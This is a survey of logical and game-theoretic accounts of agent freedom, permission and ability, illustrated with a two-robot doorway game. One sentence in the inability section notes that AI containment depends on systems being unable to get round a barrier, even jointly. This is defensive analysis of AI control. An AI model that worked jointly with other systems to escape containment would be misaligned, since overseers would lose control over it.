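# Formal accounts of agent freedom and permissible action in multi-agent systems

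## Acting where the outcome depends on others

Formal accounts of freedom and permission try to state exactly what an agent is free to do, and what it is permitted to do, when several agents act at once and none of them determines the result alone. The agents may be people, firms, robots or computer programs. Most of the tools come from logic and game theory. Logicians build languages with symbols for phrases such as "possibly" and "it is permissible that", and work out which statements follow from which. Game theorists list every combination of choices and its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how agents' interacting choices produce outcomes with respect to their preferences, where perhaps none of the agents intended those outcomes.

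A person alone in a building who is deciding whether to walk through a door only needs to know about the door. If somebody else may come through from the other side at the same moment, the same step could lead out of the room or into a collision, and the walker's choice alone does not determine which. It may then be impossible to list what one agent is free or permitted to do without considering the other agents.

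### Three questions in "free to act"

"Free to act" can mean that an agent is able to act, that no one will prevent it from acting, or that it is permitted to act. Thomas Hobbes distinguished these in 1651, in the chapter of *Leviathan* titled "Of the Liberty of Subjects" (Standard Ebooks edition). He wrote that a man confined to bed by sickness lacks the power to move, because the obstacle is in his own constitution, while a man held by walls or chains lacks liberty, because something outside him stops him. The liberty of a subject under a government, by contrast, depends on "the silence of the law" and extends to whatever the sovereign has made no rule about.

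An agent's ability to act and its permission to act can vary separately. Hobbes recalled that an English landowner could once enter his own land and remove by force anyone who wrongfully held it, until a statute took that liberty away. The statute changed what the landowner was permitted to do but not what he was physically able to do. Hobbes called laws "artificial chains", which hold because they are dangerous, rather than difficult, to break. He concluded that a man who pays a debt only for fear of prison was at liberty not to pay, since nobody stopped him from keeping the money. This conclusion is disputable, because a threat can close off an option about as effectively as a lock, but it shows how sharply he distinguished prevention from prohibition. He also counted the banks that hold back a river as an impediment to freedom, whereas most modern accounts of negative freedom count only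 obstacles that other agents put in the way.

For a single delivery robot, it is easy to distinguish whether it can go through a door, whether someone has prevented it, and whether it is permitted to. It cannot go through if its battery is flat, it has been prevented if its battery is full but someone has parked a trolley in its way, and it is not permitted to if the path is clear but a site rule forbids entry. When a second robot on the other side is also deciding whether to move, the answers to these questions start to affect one another.

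### The doorway game

Robots i and j meet at a doorway that has room for one. Each chooses Go or Wait without knowing the other's choice. A robot *passes* if it goes while the other waits. If both go, they collide. This example is original to this report. Each cell of the table lists i's payoff first and j's second.

| | j: Go | j: Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **i: Go** | 0, 0 (collision) | 3, 1 (i passes) |
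| **i: Wait** | 1, 3 (j passes) | 1, 1 (neither passes) |

A game without its payoff numbers is a *game form*. It consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, a set of outcomes, and a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of actions. If agents 1 to n have action sets A₁, …, Aₙ and S is the set of outcomes, the outcome function is o: A₁ × … × Aₙ → S. Here both action sets are {Go, Wait}, and o(Go, Wait) is the outcome in which i passes. Because the function covers every combination, the definition guarantees the *independence of agents*, which means that no choice by i can remove an action from j's set.

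The same situation can have different game forms, depending on how the modeller defines the outcomes and action sets. Miller (2007) points out in *Power in Game Forms* that different cells of the table may belong to the same outcome. A site manager who cares only about damage could describe the doorway with two outcomes, "collision" and "no collision", and three of the four cells would then have the same outcome. The action sets also reflect timing. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) contains the standard method for cases where one player moves after seeing what the other did: the second player's strategies are rules for responding. If j could watch i first, j would have four such rules (always go, always wait, copy i, do the opposite of i), and the last would always avoid a collision and still get one robot through. This game form is different from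 the one in the table.

The term "game form" comes from Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), which defines it as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes". Gibbard was studying elections, where someone must write the rules before knowing what the voters want. He proved that only a trivial game form guarantees every player, whatever the players' preferences, an action that is best against anything the others do. Miller reports that, for three or more outcomes, "trivial" means that a single player dictates the result. Miller also holds that game forms, rather than games, are the right way to represent constitutions and power relations. Many theorists of freedom also start from game forms, because what an agent can do, and what others can stop, need not depend on what anybody wants.

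A *strategic game* is a game form together with each agent's preferences over the outcomes. The payoffs in the table represent those preferences, and for most purposes only their order matters. Replacing every 3 with 300, for example, leaves each robot's ranking of the outcomes unchanged. Changing the order gives a new strategic game on the same form. If robot i has no reason to go through the door, so that passing is worth 0 to it, waiting becomes better for i whatever j does. Robot i can still go, and j can still block it, just as before.

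A *coalition* is any set of agents considered as choosing a joint action, whether or not they share an agreement or purpose. One robot counts as a coalition, and so do both together. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) uses Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin, to show why larger coalitions matter. Neither player alone can guarantee that the coins match, or that they differ, but together they can bring about either. Grouping agents into coalitions also keeps the tables manageable in games with many agents, because the rows can stand for the joint actions of one coalition and the columns for those of everyone else.

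### Dominance and Nash equilibrium

Given its preferences, an agent can sometimes judge which actions are good without guessing what the others will do. One action *strictly dominates* another if it gives the agent a better outcome whatever the others choose. It *weakly dominates* the other if its outcome is at least as good whatever the others choose, and better for at least one of their choices.

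*A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) illustrates strict dominance with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whether the other cooperates (3 rather than 2) or defects (1 rather than 0). A player who wants the highest payoff can therefore defect without forming any view about the other player, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

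In the doorway example, by contrast, neither of i's actions dominates the other, even weakly. Going is better for i if j waits (3 rather than 1) but worse if j goes (0 rather than 1). The table is symmetrical, so the same holds for j. Waiting is still a safe action for i, because it gives i exactly 1 whatever j does.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. There are four combinations to check:

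- i goes and j waits. By switching, i would fall from 3 to 1 and j from 1 to 0, so this is an equilibrium.
- i waits and j goes. The same figures apply with the robots exchanged, so this is an equilibrium too.
- Both wait. Either robot would rise from 1 to 3 by going. (The other would lose nothing by it.)
- Both go. Either robot would rise from 0 to 1 by waiting.

So there are two equilibria in definite choices and no dominant action, a pattern Apt also finds in the Battle of the Sexes game. If the robots may randomise, there is a third equilibrium. When j goes with probability q, robot i expects 3(1 − q) from going and 1 from waiting. These are equal at q = 2/3, so if each robot goes with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing its own odds. They then collide with probability 4/9, and each expects a payoff of 1, which it could have guaranteed by waiting.

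Equilibrium alone does not determine which robot should wait. Each robot prefers the equilibrium in which it passes and the other waits. If both act on that preference, they collide, even though each robot's action is part of an equilibrium.

Dominance and equilibrium can also favour different actions. Apt adds a third option, Edge, to Matching Pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If either player chooses Edge, both get −1. Heads weakly dominates Edge because it does better against one of the opponent's choices and equally well against the others. Yet both players choosing Edge is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can avoid the −1 by switching alone, and it is the only one in definite choices. Edge would therefore be impermissible if agents had to avoid weakly dominated actions, but it would be the only permissible action if they had to choose one that belongs to such an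 equilibrium.

### Possible, obligatory, permissible

Modal logic describes the same table in terms of which statements are true in which outcomes. A statement p is necessary, written □p ("box p"), if it is true in every possible outcome, and possible, written ◇p ("diamond p"), if it is true in at least one. The four outcomes of the doorway game correspond to what logicians usually call possible worlds. Each operator can define the other, because p is possible exactly when its negation is not necessary, so ◇p is equivalent to ¬□¬p. For the two robots, "at most one robot passes" is necessary, "i passes" is possible but not necessary, and "both robots pass" is impossible.

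Logics of action represent who does what, which box and diamond alone do not. They do this by fixing one agent's choice and evaluating what holds in all the outcomes that remain. If i waits, two outcomes remain, and neither is a collision. This idea underlies *STIT*, a family of logics named for "seeing to it that", and *effectivity*, which describes the sets of outcomes within which an agent or coalition can force the result to fall.

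Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, follows the same pattern. Its benchmark system is standard deontic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces to work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. The system marks off some worlds as acceptable, with the requirement that there is always at least one, and gives three operators their meaning from that set:

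- p is *obligatory*, Op, if p holds in every acceptable world.
- p is *permissible*, Pp, if p holds in some acceptable world.
- p is *impermissible* (a prohibition applies to it) if p holds in no acceptable world.

Permission is the dual of obligation, just as the diamond is the dual of the box, so Pp is defined as ¬O¬p. Under this definition, something is permissible if there is no obligation to the contrary. This is weak permission, which requires only one acceptable case, whereas strong permission covers every action with the property in question.

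The rest of the system follows from three principles. First, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. Second, if p is obligatory, its negation is not, because the system requires at least one acceptable world, and p and its negation cannot both be true there. Third, every logical truth is obligatory, which logicians accept mainly as a technical convenience. Critics have contested all three principles, but no one disputes that obligation differs from necessity in that people and robots can fail to do what is obligatory, whereas what is necessary is true.

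Suppose the site's only rule is that there be no collision, so the three other outcomes are acceptable. "Robot i goes" is permissible because it holds in the acceptable outcome where i passes, and "Robot j goes" is permissible for the same reason. "Both go" is impermissible, so a permission for each robot to go does not imply a permission for both to go. The rule also makes it obligatory that at least one robot waits, but it is not obligatory that i waits, and it is not obligatory that j waits.

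An outcome can be permissible even when the agent has no action that guarantees it. Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently showed how to define the deontic operators from the modal ones. In Kanger's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a constant d stands for "all normative demands are met", and Op ("p is obligatory") means □(d → p). Pp ("p is permissible") therefore means ◇(d ∧ p), so whatever is permissible is possible. Here, "possible" means only that p holds somewhere in the table. "Robot i passes" is both possible and permissible, but no action of i's makes it true, because i passes only if j waits.

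In the doorway example, standard deontic logic also has trouble with the intuitive claim that if j goes, i ought to wait. One translation puts the whole conditional under the operator, O(j goes → i waits). This only restates the rule against collisions and is equivalent to O(i goes → j waits), so it does not single out i as the one to yield. The other translation, (j goes) → O(i waits), is false whenever j goes, because the acceptable outcomes still include the one where i passes. Roderick Chisholm raised a puzzle of this general kind in 1963, about a man who ought to go to help his neighbours but does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is now almost universally accepted that no one-place operator combined with an ordinary "if … then" can express what Chisholm's example requires. The usual repair is a two-place operator, O(q | p), for what is obligatory on the supposition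 that p.

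## Ability: what an agent can bring about whatever others do

Most formal accounts of ability require that the agent have an action that brings about the result whatever the other agents do. Possibility is too weak a definition, because robot i may get through the doorway without having any action that guarantees it.

### Alpha-effectivity and beta-effectivity

Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, gives the usual definition together with a weaker one. Both concern a coalition C and a set X of outcomes in a game form:

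- C is *alpha-effective* for X if C has some joint action that leads to an outcome in X against every joint action of the other agents.
- C is *beta-effective* for X if, for every joint action of the other agents, C has some joint action that leads to an outcome in X.

The definitions differ only in the order of "some" and "every". An alpha-effective coalition can fix its action in advance, whereas a beta-effective one may need a different action for each thing the others might do. Alpha-effectivity implies beta-effectivity, because an action that works whatever the others do also works against each particular thing they might do.

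| Result | i alone, alpha | i alone, beta | i and j together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | yes | yes | yes |
| Exactly one robot passes | no | yes | yes |
| Robot i passes | no | no | yes |
| Both robots pass | no | no | no |

Robot i can ensure that there is no collision by waiting. It cannot ensure that it passes, and it is not even beta-effective for passing, because no action gets it through if j goes. It is beta-effective for "exactly one robot passes", because it can wait if j goes and go if j waits. It cannot ensure this outcome, because neither action works in both cases.

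Two agents can be beta-effective for opposite results. Robot i could also prevent either robot from passing by doing the same as j, since the two would then either collide or both wait. So i is beta-effective for "exactly one passes" and, by symmetry, j is beta-effective for the opposite. This cannot happen with alpha-effectivity, because if i had an action that forced the outcome into X and j had one that forced it out of X, they could perform both actions at once, and the outcome would have to be both in X and outside it. A coalition is beta-effective for X exactly when the other agents are not alpha-effective for the opposite of X, so beta-effectivity means only that the others cannot rule X out. From here on, "can ensure" means "is alpha-effective for".

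An agent who can produce an outcome only by responding to what others do can sometimes guarantee it by joining a coalition. Pauly describes a three-player game in which player 2 always has a reply that produces a certain outcome, but which reply works depends on what the others do. Players 1 and 2 together can guarantee that outcome whatever player 3 does, because they can match their actions in advance.

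### STIT: what an agent sees to

Effectivity describes what an agent could do but not what it actually does. Philosophers have wanted a language for both, partly because judgements of responsibility depend on both. Graham Oddie and Pavel Tichý's *The Logic of Ability, Freedom and Responsibility* (*Studia Logica*, 1982) is an early modal account. In 1988 Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed treating "agent i sees to it that φ" as a modal operator, and the STIT family of logics grew out of their proposal.

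STIT models represent time as branching towards the future. A *moment* is a point at which agents choose, and a *history* is one complete course of events running through it. The doorway game has a single moment with four histories, one for each outcome.

An agent's choice narrows down the histories but usually leaves more than one. Each agent's choices *partition* the histories into *cells*, which are groups that do not overlap and that together include every history. Robot i's two cells are {collision, i passes} for Go and {j passes, neither passes} for Wait. Robot j's cells are {collision, j passes} and {i passes, neither passes}.

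The plain STIT operator, which logicians often name after Brian Chellas, is written [i stit]φ and read "i sees to it that φ". It holds at a given history if φ is true at every history in the cell that i has chosen. If i waits, it sees to it that there is no collision. If i goes and j waits, i passes but has not seen to it that it passes, because its cell also contains a history in which they collide.

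The operator extends to groups, whose cells are the overlaps of their members' cells. When i goes and j waits, the only history in both cells is the one where i passes, so the two robots together see to it that i passes. In *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*, Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2013) describe the operator as reasoning with other things equal, about what is necessary when the group's current actions are held fixed. For the empty group, nothing is held fixed, so the operator reduces to the box of ordinary modal logic.

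Under the plain operator, agents see to things that are inevitable. "At most one robot passes" is true in all four histories, so each robot sees to it whatever it does. The *deliberative* operator avoids this by also requiring that φ be false at some history through the moment. A waiting robot still deliberatively sees to it that there is no collision, since a collision was possible, but neither robot deliberatively sees to it that at most one passes. As a result, an agent can deliberatively see to something without deliberatively seeing to everything that follows from it. For example, any statement that is true in every history follows from "there is no collision", but a robot that deliberatively sees to it that there is no collision does not deliberatively see to any such statement.

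Ability in STIT is the possibility of seeing to something, written ◇[i stit]φ. The diamond ranges over all histories through the moment, including those in which i chooses differently. Even at the history where the robots collide, i could have seen to it that they did not, which is why philosophers use the formula to analyse "could have done otherwise". The formula is true exactly when i is alpha-effective for φ at that moment. Robot i may pass but cannot ensure that it does, so ◇(i passes) is true while ◇[i stit](i passes) is false.

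STIT models also assume the independence of agents. However we choose one cell for each agent, at least one history must lie in all the chosen cells. Therefore, if i can see to φ and j can see to ψ, then φ and ψ can be true together, so no agent can ensure what another can prevent. John Horty later built a logic of obligation on the same cells.

### Coalition Logic

Older modal logics of action list, for each agent, the states it can bring about from the present one. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, objects that such a model considers the agents in isolation. If agent 1 can bring about one state and agent 2 another, the model does not specify what happens when both act at once. His Coalition Logic attaches to every state a game form whose outcomes are also states. The formula [C]φ means that, in the present state's game form, coalition C is alpha-effective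 for the set of states where φ is true.

Coalition Logic adds five main principles to ordinary propositional logic. In these principles, ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true, ⊥ for a contradiction, ∅ for the coalition with no members and N for the coalition of all agents.

- *Safety*: [C]⊤. Every coalition has at least one joint action.
- *Liveness*: ¬[C]⊥. No coalition can ensure a contradiction.
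- *Monotonicity*: [C](φ ∧ ψ) → [C]φ. A coalition that can ensure two things at once can ensure either one.
- *Superadditivity*: ([C]φ ∧ [D]ψ) → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ), if C and D have no members in common. Separate coalitions can combine their powers.
- *Maximality*: ¬[∅]¬φ → [N]φ. If φ is not ruled out, all the agents together can bring it about.

By superadditivity, if two coalitions with no common members can each ensure an outcome, they can ensure both outcomes together. Robot i can ensure that i does not pass and robot j can ensure that j does not pass, so together they can ensure that neither does. The coalitions must have no common members because an agent cannot perform two of its actions at once. Robot i can ensure that it has moved by going, or that it has not moved by waiting, but it cannot ensure both. Superadditivity sets only a lower limit on what a coalition can do. In Matching Pennies,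 the players can ensure more together than they could by combining what each can ensure alone.

Safety and superadditivity together imply that adding members never weakens a coalition, since the new members can at least ensure ⊤. Pauly mentions a possible counterexample from robot football, in which a team may lose its ability to win when a malfunctioning robot joins it and keeps blocking the opponents' goal. He adds that a different model of the example might avoid the problem, and this seems right. The broken robot was not on the pitch before it joined, so its arrival changes the game form. If it had already been on the pitch, outside the coalition but free to block the goal, the team could not have guaranteed a win even before it joined.

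Pauly proves that deciding whether a formula of Coalition Logic is true in some model is PSPACE-complete, making it one of the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. He attributes this difficulty to the way coalitions combine their members' strategies. Without this, he notes, the problem would be NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe to be easier.

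### A correction to Pauly's theorem

An *effectivity function* lists, for every coalition, the sets of outcomes for which that coalition is effective. Pauly claims in his thesis that any such function satisfying set versions of the five principles gives the alpha-effective powers of coalitions in some game form. Later authors call these functions *playable*.

In *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini show that this is false when there are infinitely many outcomes. Their counterexample has one player, and its outcomes are the natural numbers. The player is effective for every infinite set of numbers and for no finite set, and the empty coalition is effective for every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. All the conditions hold, but no one-player game form fits the example, because each action in such a game form leads to a single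 outcome and so makes the player effective for a set with one member. The original proof fails for the empty coalition because it relies on a coalition's members choosing to force a set, and the empty coalition has no members.

The repair is to require *true playability*. A playable function is truly playable if, whenever all the agents together can force the outcome into a set, they can also force one particular outcome in that set. Goranko and colleagues prove that the truly playable functions are exactly those that come from game forms. With finitely many outcomes, as in the doorway game, every playable function is truly playable, so the correction changes nothing. The axioms of Coalition Logic also remain complete, because its language cannot express the difference between playable and truly playable functions. If a function is playable but not truly playable, a game form can be built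 by adding one more agent, a "decider" who picks the outcome whenever the others leave several open. Every non-empty coalition of the original agents then has exactly the powers that the function gave it.

### Ability over many steps

Coalition Logic covers one round of action at a time. Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL) extends it to sequences of rounds. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) describes ATL's models as systems of states in which the agents' simultaneous actions determine the next state. A strategy assigns an action to each state the agent might be in. Once a coalition has fixed its strategies, the other agents' actions determine which infinite sequence of states follows. The coalition can ensure a result if some choice of strategies makes the result true on every sequence that could follow. A result can be that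 a condition holds in the next state, in every future state, or until another condition holds.

Suppose that the robots repeat the doorway game until both are through, and that a collision leaves both where they were. Robot i can ensure that they never collide by always waiting. It cannot ensure that it eventually passes, because j might choose the same action as i in every round, and then neither would get through. Together they can ensure that both pass within two rounds by having i go first and j second.

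Long-run ability in ATL breaks down into single steps. A coalition can ensure that ψ holds until φ does if φ is already true, or if ψ is true and the coalition can ensure that the next state is one from which it has the same ability. A program can therefore find the states where the coalition has this ability by working backwards. It starts with the states where φ is true, and at each stage adds the states where ψ is true and the coalition can ensure that the next state is in the set found so far.

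### When agents' actions exclude each other

The independence of agents is a natural assumption for choices such as votes, where any combination of ballots is possible, but less natural for agents who share a physical space. *A minimal coalition logic* (Li and Ju 2024) collects several counterexamples, two of them from the computer scientist Marek Sergot. In the simplest, two people are in a room with one chair. Either can sit on it, but they cannot both sit at once. In Sergot's doorway example, either of two agents in a room can walk into the next one, but the doorway is too narrow for both at once. He also describes a vase that one agent can move indoors and another can move to a third place, but these moves cannot both happen at once.

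An obvious reply is that the agents' real actions are attempts, since two people can always *try* to sit on the chair at the same time. Li and Ju answer that this trivialises the notion of an available action, because every combination of actions then becomes available. They also argue that it fits badly with the assumption that every combination has exactly one outcome, since it is unclear who gets the chair if both try. The second objection is stronger. A model of attempts can still represent the fact that two people cannot share the chair, by having no outcome in which both are sitting on it. But it needs an outcome for the case where both try, and the modeller may have no good reason to choose one outcome over another. The doorway game avoids this problem only by stipulating that two robots who both go will collide.

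Li and Ju therefore propose a weaker logic in which an action is available to an agent if it can be combined with some actions of the others, not necessarily all. They also drop the assumptions that every coalition always has an action and that everyone's actions together determine a single outcome. Superadditivity fails in this logic. In one of their examples, Adam and Bob are trapped in a laboratory where toxic gas may leak, and there is only one mask. Each can guarantee his own survival by wearing the mask, but they have no joint action that guarantees that both survive.

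Giving up independence also weakens what "able" means: an agent's action must secure the result whatever the others do that is compatible with that action, rather than whatever they do. In Sergot's doorway, i gets through whenever it performs the action of passing, because that action can only occur when j stays put. Each agent is therefore able to ensure that it passes in the minimal logic, but neither has this ability in the version with collisions. The weaker logic is well suited to recording which actions can occur together, but determining whether i can count on getting through the door requires the stronger notion.

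The assumption of a single outcome is disputed in a similar way. In another of Sergot's examples, both agents try to pass, and either both fail or the slightly stronger one gets through. Modellers often handle such cases by treating the environment as one more agent, much like the decider above. Sergot finds this strained in some cases. If two people throw a vase out of a window and it breaks, it seems strange to say that nature also acted to break it.

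### Ability without knowing how

Someone who does not know a safe's combination can still make the finger movements that would open it. Under the definitions so far, that person can ensure that the safe opens. Li and Ju explicitly accept this in their logic, where an action can be available to a coalition even if the coalition does not know this.

An agent may be able to do something without knowing how, because knowing how requires one action that works in every situation the agent considers possible. For example, a robot faces two buttons and knows that one of them opens a door, but not which. In each of the two situations it considers possible, some button works, so the robot is able to open the door and may even know that it is able. But no single button works in both situations, so it does not know how to open the door. The same reversal of "some" and "every" separates alpha-effectivity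 from beta-effectivity. If a modeller represents the wiring of the buttons as a choice made by an extra agent, the robot is only beta-effective for opening the door. So whether alpha-effectivity requires knowledge depends on whether the game form represents the facts the agent does not know as somebody's choice.

Logicians have added knowledge operators to STIT and to Coalition Logic to distinguish having an ability from knowing how to use it. Which notion is appropriate depends on the purpose. Holding a robot responsible for leaving a door shut would normally require that it knew how to open the door. To be certain that the door will stay shut, one must show that the robot lacks even the plain ability to open it, because it might press the right button by luck.

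### When one choice may depend on another

In ATL, as in the doorway game, nobody sees the others' current moves before acting. Newman and colleagues relax this by attaching an order of play to each statement of ability, so that each agent sees the earlier agents' choices before making its own. In their example, agent b wins if its move matches agent a's. Agent b cannot ensure a win in ordinary ATL, but it can when a moves first.

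In the doorway game, whichever robot moves second can ensure that exactly one passes. Beta-effectivity thus becomes a real ability once the agent can see the actions it has to respond to. With more agents, there are intermediate cases. If a, b and c move in that order, the coalition of a and c has one member who must act before b and another who can respond to b.

Newman and colleagues prove that acting later never reduces what a coalition can ensure, and that once the order is fixed, either the coalition can ensure that φ is true in the next state or the remaining agents can ensure that it is false. This can fail when agents act simultaneously. In the doorway game, for example, neither robot can settle whether exactly one passes. These results concern only ability, and moving first can be an advantage when preferences matter. If robot i goes first and robot j sees this, j does better by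 waiting, which gives i its best result. Robot i still has not *ensured* that it passes, because j could have gone anyway.

### Inability and actual effectivity

*A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) adds to Coalition Logic an operator for what a coalition cannot ensure. The operator is the negation of [C]φ, so it does not make the language more expressive. Wang's aim is to study the logical properties of inability. A coalition is unable to ensure φ if, for each of its joint actions, the others have some reply that makes φ false. The reply may differ from action to action, so the others may still be unable to ensure that φ is false.

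If a coalition cannot ensure an outcome, neither can any smaller coalition within it, but two coalitions that cannot ensure it separately may be able to do so together. For example, neither robot alone can ensure that exactly one passes, but the two together can. This matters for containing AI systems, one of the applications Wang has in mind, because safety there depends on the contained system being unable to get round the barrier. Showing that each of several systems cannot get round it alone would not show that they cannot do so jointly.

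*Inquisitive Action Logic* (Ciardelli, 2026) uses an *actual* effectivity function, which contains only the sets of outcomes that remain possible after each of the agent's actions. The effectivity functions of Coalition Logic also include every superset of those sets. In the doorway game, robot i's actual effectivity function contains two sets, {collision, i passes} and {j passes, neither passes}, while its ordinary effectivity function contains seven.

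The actual effectivity function, though the shorter list, can contain information that the ordinary one loses. Suppose that i can either lock a gate, so that it stays shut, or leave it unlocked, so that j decides whether it opens. According to the ordinary effectivity function, i can force {shut} and, trivially, {shut, open}. The function would contain the same sets if i could only lock the gate. Only the actual effectivity function shows whether i can leave the decision to j.

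Ciardelli also uses it to separate forcing a result from determining the answer to a question. Alice moulds a clay animal while Bob, without looking, chooses the colour to paint it. Alice determines its shape and Bob determines its colour, so if their brother asked for a red cat and got a blue one, he should complain to Bob. An agent determines the answer to a question if the answer is open beforehand and every action available to the agent settles it. To be able to force a result, an agent needs only one action that guarantees it. Robot i can force there to be no collision, but it does not determine whether there is one, because if it goes, the answer depends on what j does.

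Ciardelli also proves which lists of sets can be the actual effectivity functions of individual agents in a game form with at least two agents. Every agent must have at least one set, each agent's sets must have the same union, and any selection of one set per agent must have an outcome in common. The last condition is again the independence of agents. No one has yet found the corresponding conditions for coalitions, which are harder because coalitions can overlap or contain one another.

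## Freedom as not being prevented by other agents

If robot i goes through the doorway while j happens to wait, most people would say that i was free to pass because nobody stopped it, even though i could not have ensured that it would pass. *Negative freedom*, the absence of prevention by other agents, therefore seems to require less than the ability to ensure a result. Theorists disagree about whether it requires only that nobody would stop the agent if it tried, or that nobody could.

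### Prevention as things stand

The least demanding account is the "pure negative" conception, on which a person is unfree to do something if and only if the conduct or dispositions of other people prevent it (Carter and Kramer 2008, *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*). It covers any action, however trivial, and any prevention, however well justified. Dispositions matter because the test is what would happen if the person tried. Someone who never tries a door may still be unfree to go through it, if a guard would have stepped in. *On the Counterfactual Dimension of Negative Liberty* (Kramer 2003) gives such dispositions a central role in setting the bounds of people's freedom, even when nobody ever acts on them.

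In *Freedom, Power, and Success*, Braham (2004) turns this test into a number between 0 and 1. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees proposed such a *freedom function* in 2003. It assigns each freedom a value for how far a person can expect to be in a position to exercise it. In their example, the value for freedom of expression depends on how likely it is that nobody would stop a person shouting "Down with the Government" in Whitehall at a certain time, at Piccadilly Circus, or on other occasions. They left open where these probabilities come from, and Braham derives them from a game form.

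In his model, each agent either supports or opposes i's performing some action φ. Support might be a signature, a nod or simply staying out of the way, and i counts as supporting φ when it tries to do it. The rules of the situation determine which coalitions of supporters are *winning*, meaning that their support is enough for i to do φ. If p(S) is the probability that the supporters are exactly the members of S, then i's freedom to do φ is its probability of success given that it tries:

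Γᵢ = (sum of p(S) over winning coalitions that contain i) ÷ (sum of p(S) over all coalitions that contain i)

In the doorway, i supports its own passing by going, and j supports it by waiting. The coalition {i} forms when both robots go and collide, and {i, j} forms when i goes and j waits. Of these two coalitions containing i, only {i, j} is winning. If i goes with probability g and j independently waits with probability w, then Γᵢ = gw ÷ (gw + g(1 − w)) = w. Robot i's freedom to pass is therefore 1/2 if j's two actions are equally likely, and 0.9 if j waits nine times in ten. In the equilibrium where each robot goes with probability 2/3, it is 1/3. Because g cancels out, i's freedom to pass does not depend on how often i tries to pass.

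An agent always scores 1 for a result it can ensure, as i does for avoiding a collision. But i also scores 1 for passing if j is certain to wait, even though i cannot ensure that it passes. Braham identifies freedom with what researchers on voting power call *success*, getting the outcome one chooses, whether or not one could have forced it.

### Freedom as membership of powerful coalitions

Braham's slogan is that "freedom is membership of powerful coalitions". When i goes and j waits, i is free to pass because it belongs to the coalition {i, j}, which is powerful enough to get it through.

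Braham argues that prevention, too, is done by coalitions. In an earlier book, Ian Carter had defined a person as unfree to do something if some other agent prevents it, and free if every other agent refrains from preventing it. Braham's counterexample is a society of four people, a, b, c and d, in which a needs the consent of at least two of the others to act. If all three refuse, a is not free to act, but it is hard to say which individual is preventing it. Had b alone consented, a would still have been one consent short, and the same is true of c and of d. If b consents and only c and d refuse, either of them could free a by consenting, so each of them prevents a from acting. Under the individual definition, therefore, someone prevents a from acting when two people refuse, but no one does when all three refuse.

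This argument assumes that a person prevents something only if it would have happened had that person chosen otherwise. Suppose three people lean on a door that two could keep shut. Anyone who thinks each of the three is helping to keep it shut will reject the assumption. Braham also grants that Carter's definition would withstand the argument if "agent" included groups. Either way, a definition of prevention has to allow for people who jointly stop something that none of them could have permitted alone.

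The value of a's freedom depends on the decision rule and on how willing the others are to consent. The table gives this value for three rules, assuming that each of the others consents independently with the same probability.

| Consent that a needs | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular person | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Any two of three people | 0.216 | 0.5 | 0.972 |
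| Two particular people | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Braham points out that an oligarchy in which several people each hold a veto leaves agent a less free than a single dictator does, because a has to win over all of them. He also notes that if each person is as likely to consent as to refuse, a is exactly as free under a dictator as under majority rule. To those who find this unacceptable, he replies that they are objecting to negative freedom itself. Isaiah Berlin distinguished the question of who governs me from the question of how far the government interferes with me. The equality between dictatorship and majority rule holds only when the probability of consent is exactly one half. Majority rule leaves a freer than a dictator would if people are more likely to consent than to refuse, and less free if they are more likely to refuse.

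The meaning of a value such as 0.9 is disputed. Carter, Kramer and Hillel Steiner hold that a particular freedom either exists or does not, so 0.9 could only be the probability that i is free to pass. Braham agrees that a particular freedom cannot partly exist, and tentatively treats the number as summing up the many particular occasions on which i might act. If j waits on nine of the next ten occasions, i will be free to pass on those nine and unfree on the other. Braham also concedes that the measure has limited practical use, because the game form is seldom clear enough to calculate it outside settings such as bureaucracies.

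### Becoming freer by wanting less

Hobbes at one point held that people are free as long as nobody stops them doing what they want to do. Berlin objected that people could then make themselves free by adjusting their desires to whatever others allow. *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (Moen 2024) calls this "liberation by adaption". On Hobbes's view, a locked door would stop limiting robot i's freedom if the errand that required passing through it were deleted from i's task list. Most theorists have therefore kept desires out of the definition, so that a locked door makes i unfree to pass whether or not i wants to.

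Dowding and van Hees (2007), in *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom*, argue that definitions of freedom that ignore preferences have counter-intuitive results of their own. According to Carter and Kramer, the paper's central claim is that even a pure negative theory must allow a person's preferences to help determine that person's freedom.

A variation on the doorway game shows how this could happen. Suppose j can read i's task list, and j goes if the list includes passing through the door but waits if it does not. As long as i wants to pass, i would fail if it tried. Once i drops the task, it would succeed if it tried. Under the definition "i is free to pass if it would succeed on trying", i therefore becomes free to pass by ceasing to want to, even though the definition does not mention desire.

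Carter and Kramer reply by distinguishing direct from indirect dependence on preferences. They agree that direct dependence, where the preference itself settles whether the person is free, would be unacceptable, but they consider indirect dependence unavoidable and unobjectionable. The dependence in the variation above is indirect, because dropping the errand changes what j would do, and any other cause of the same change in j would have freed i just as well. This seems to answer Berlin's worry about people who call themselves free while the door stays locked, since j would no longer prevent i from acting.

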